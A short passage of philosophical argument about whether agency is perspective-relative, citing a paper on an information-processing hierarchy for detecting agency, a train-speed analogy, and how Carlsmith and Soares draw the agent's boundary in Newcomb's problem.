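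*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of someone's perspective rather than of the system. It proposes three ordered classes of information processing and argues that only systems capable of the highest class can be agents. But it starts with systems that receive information from outside, so it also needs a boundary between the system and its surroundings.

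The objection also does not account for claims that are both relative and objective. A train's speed depends on the frame of reference, but it is a fact that the train is moving at 50 miles an hour relative to the track. Passengers rarely disagree about which frame to use, because they want to know when they will arrive. In Newcomb's problem, people do disagree about the frame, which is where to draw the agent's boundary. Carlsmith drew it around the whole person, while Soares drew it around the decision algorithm, wherever it runs.
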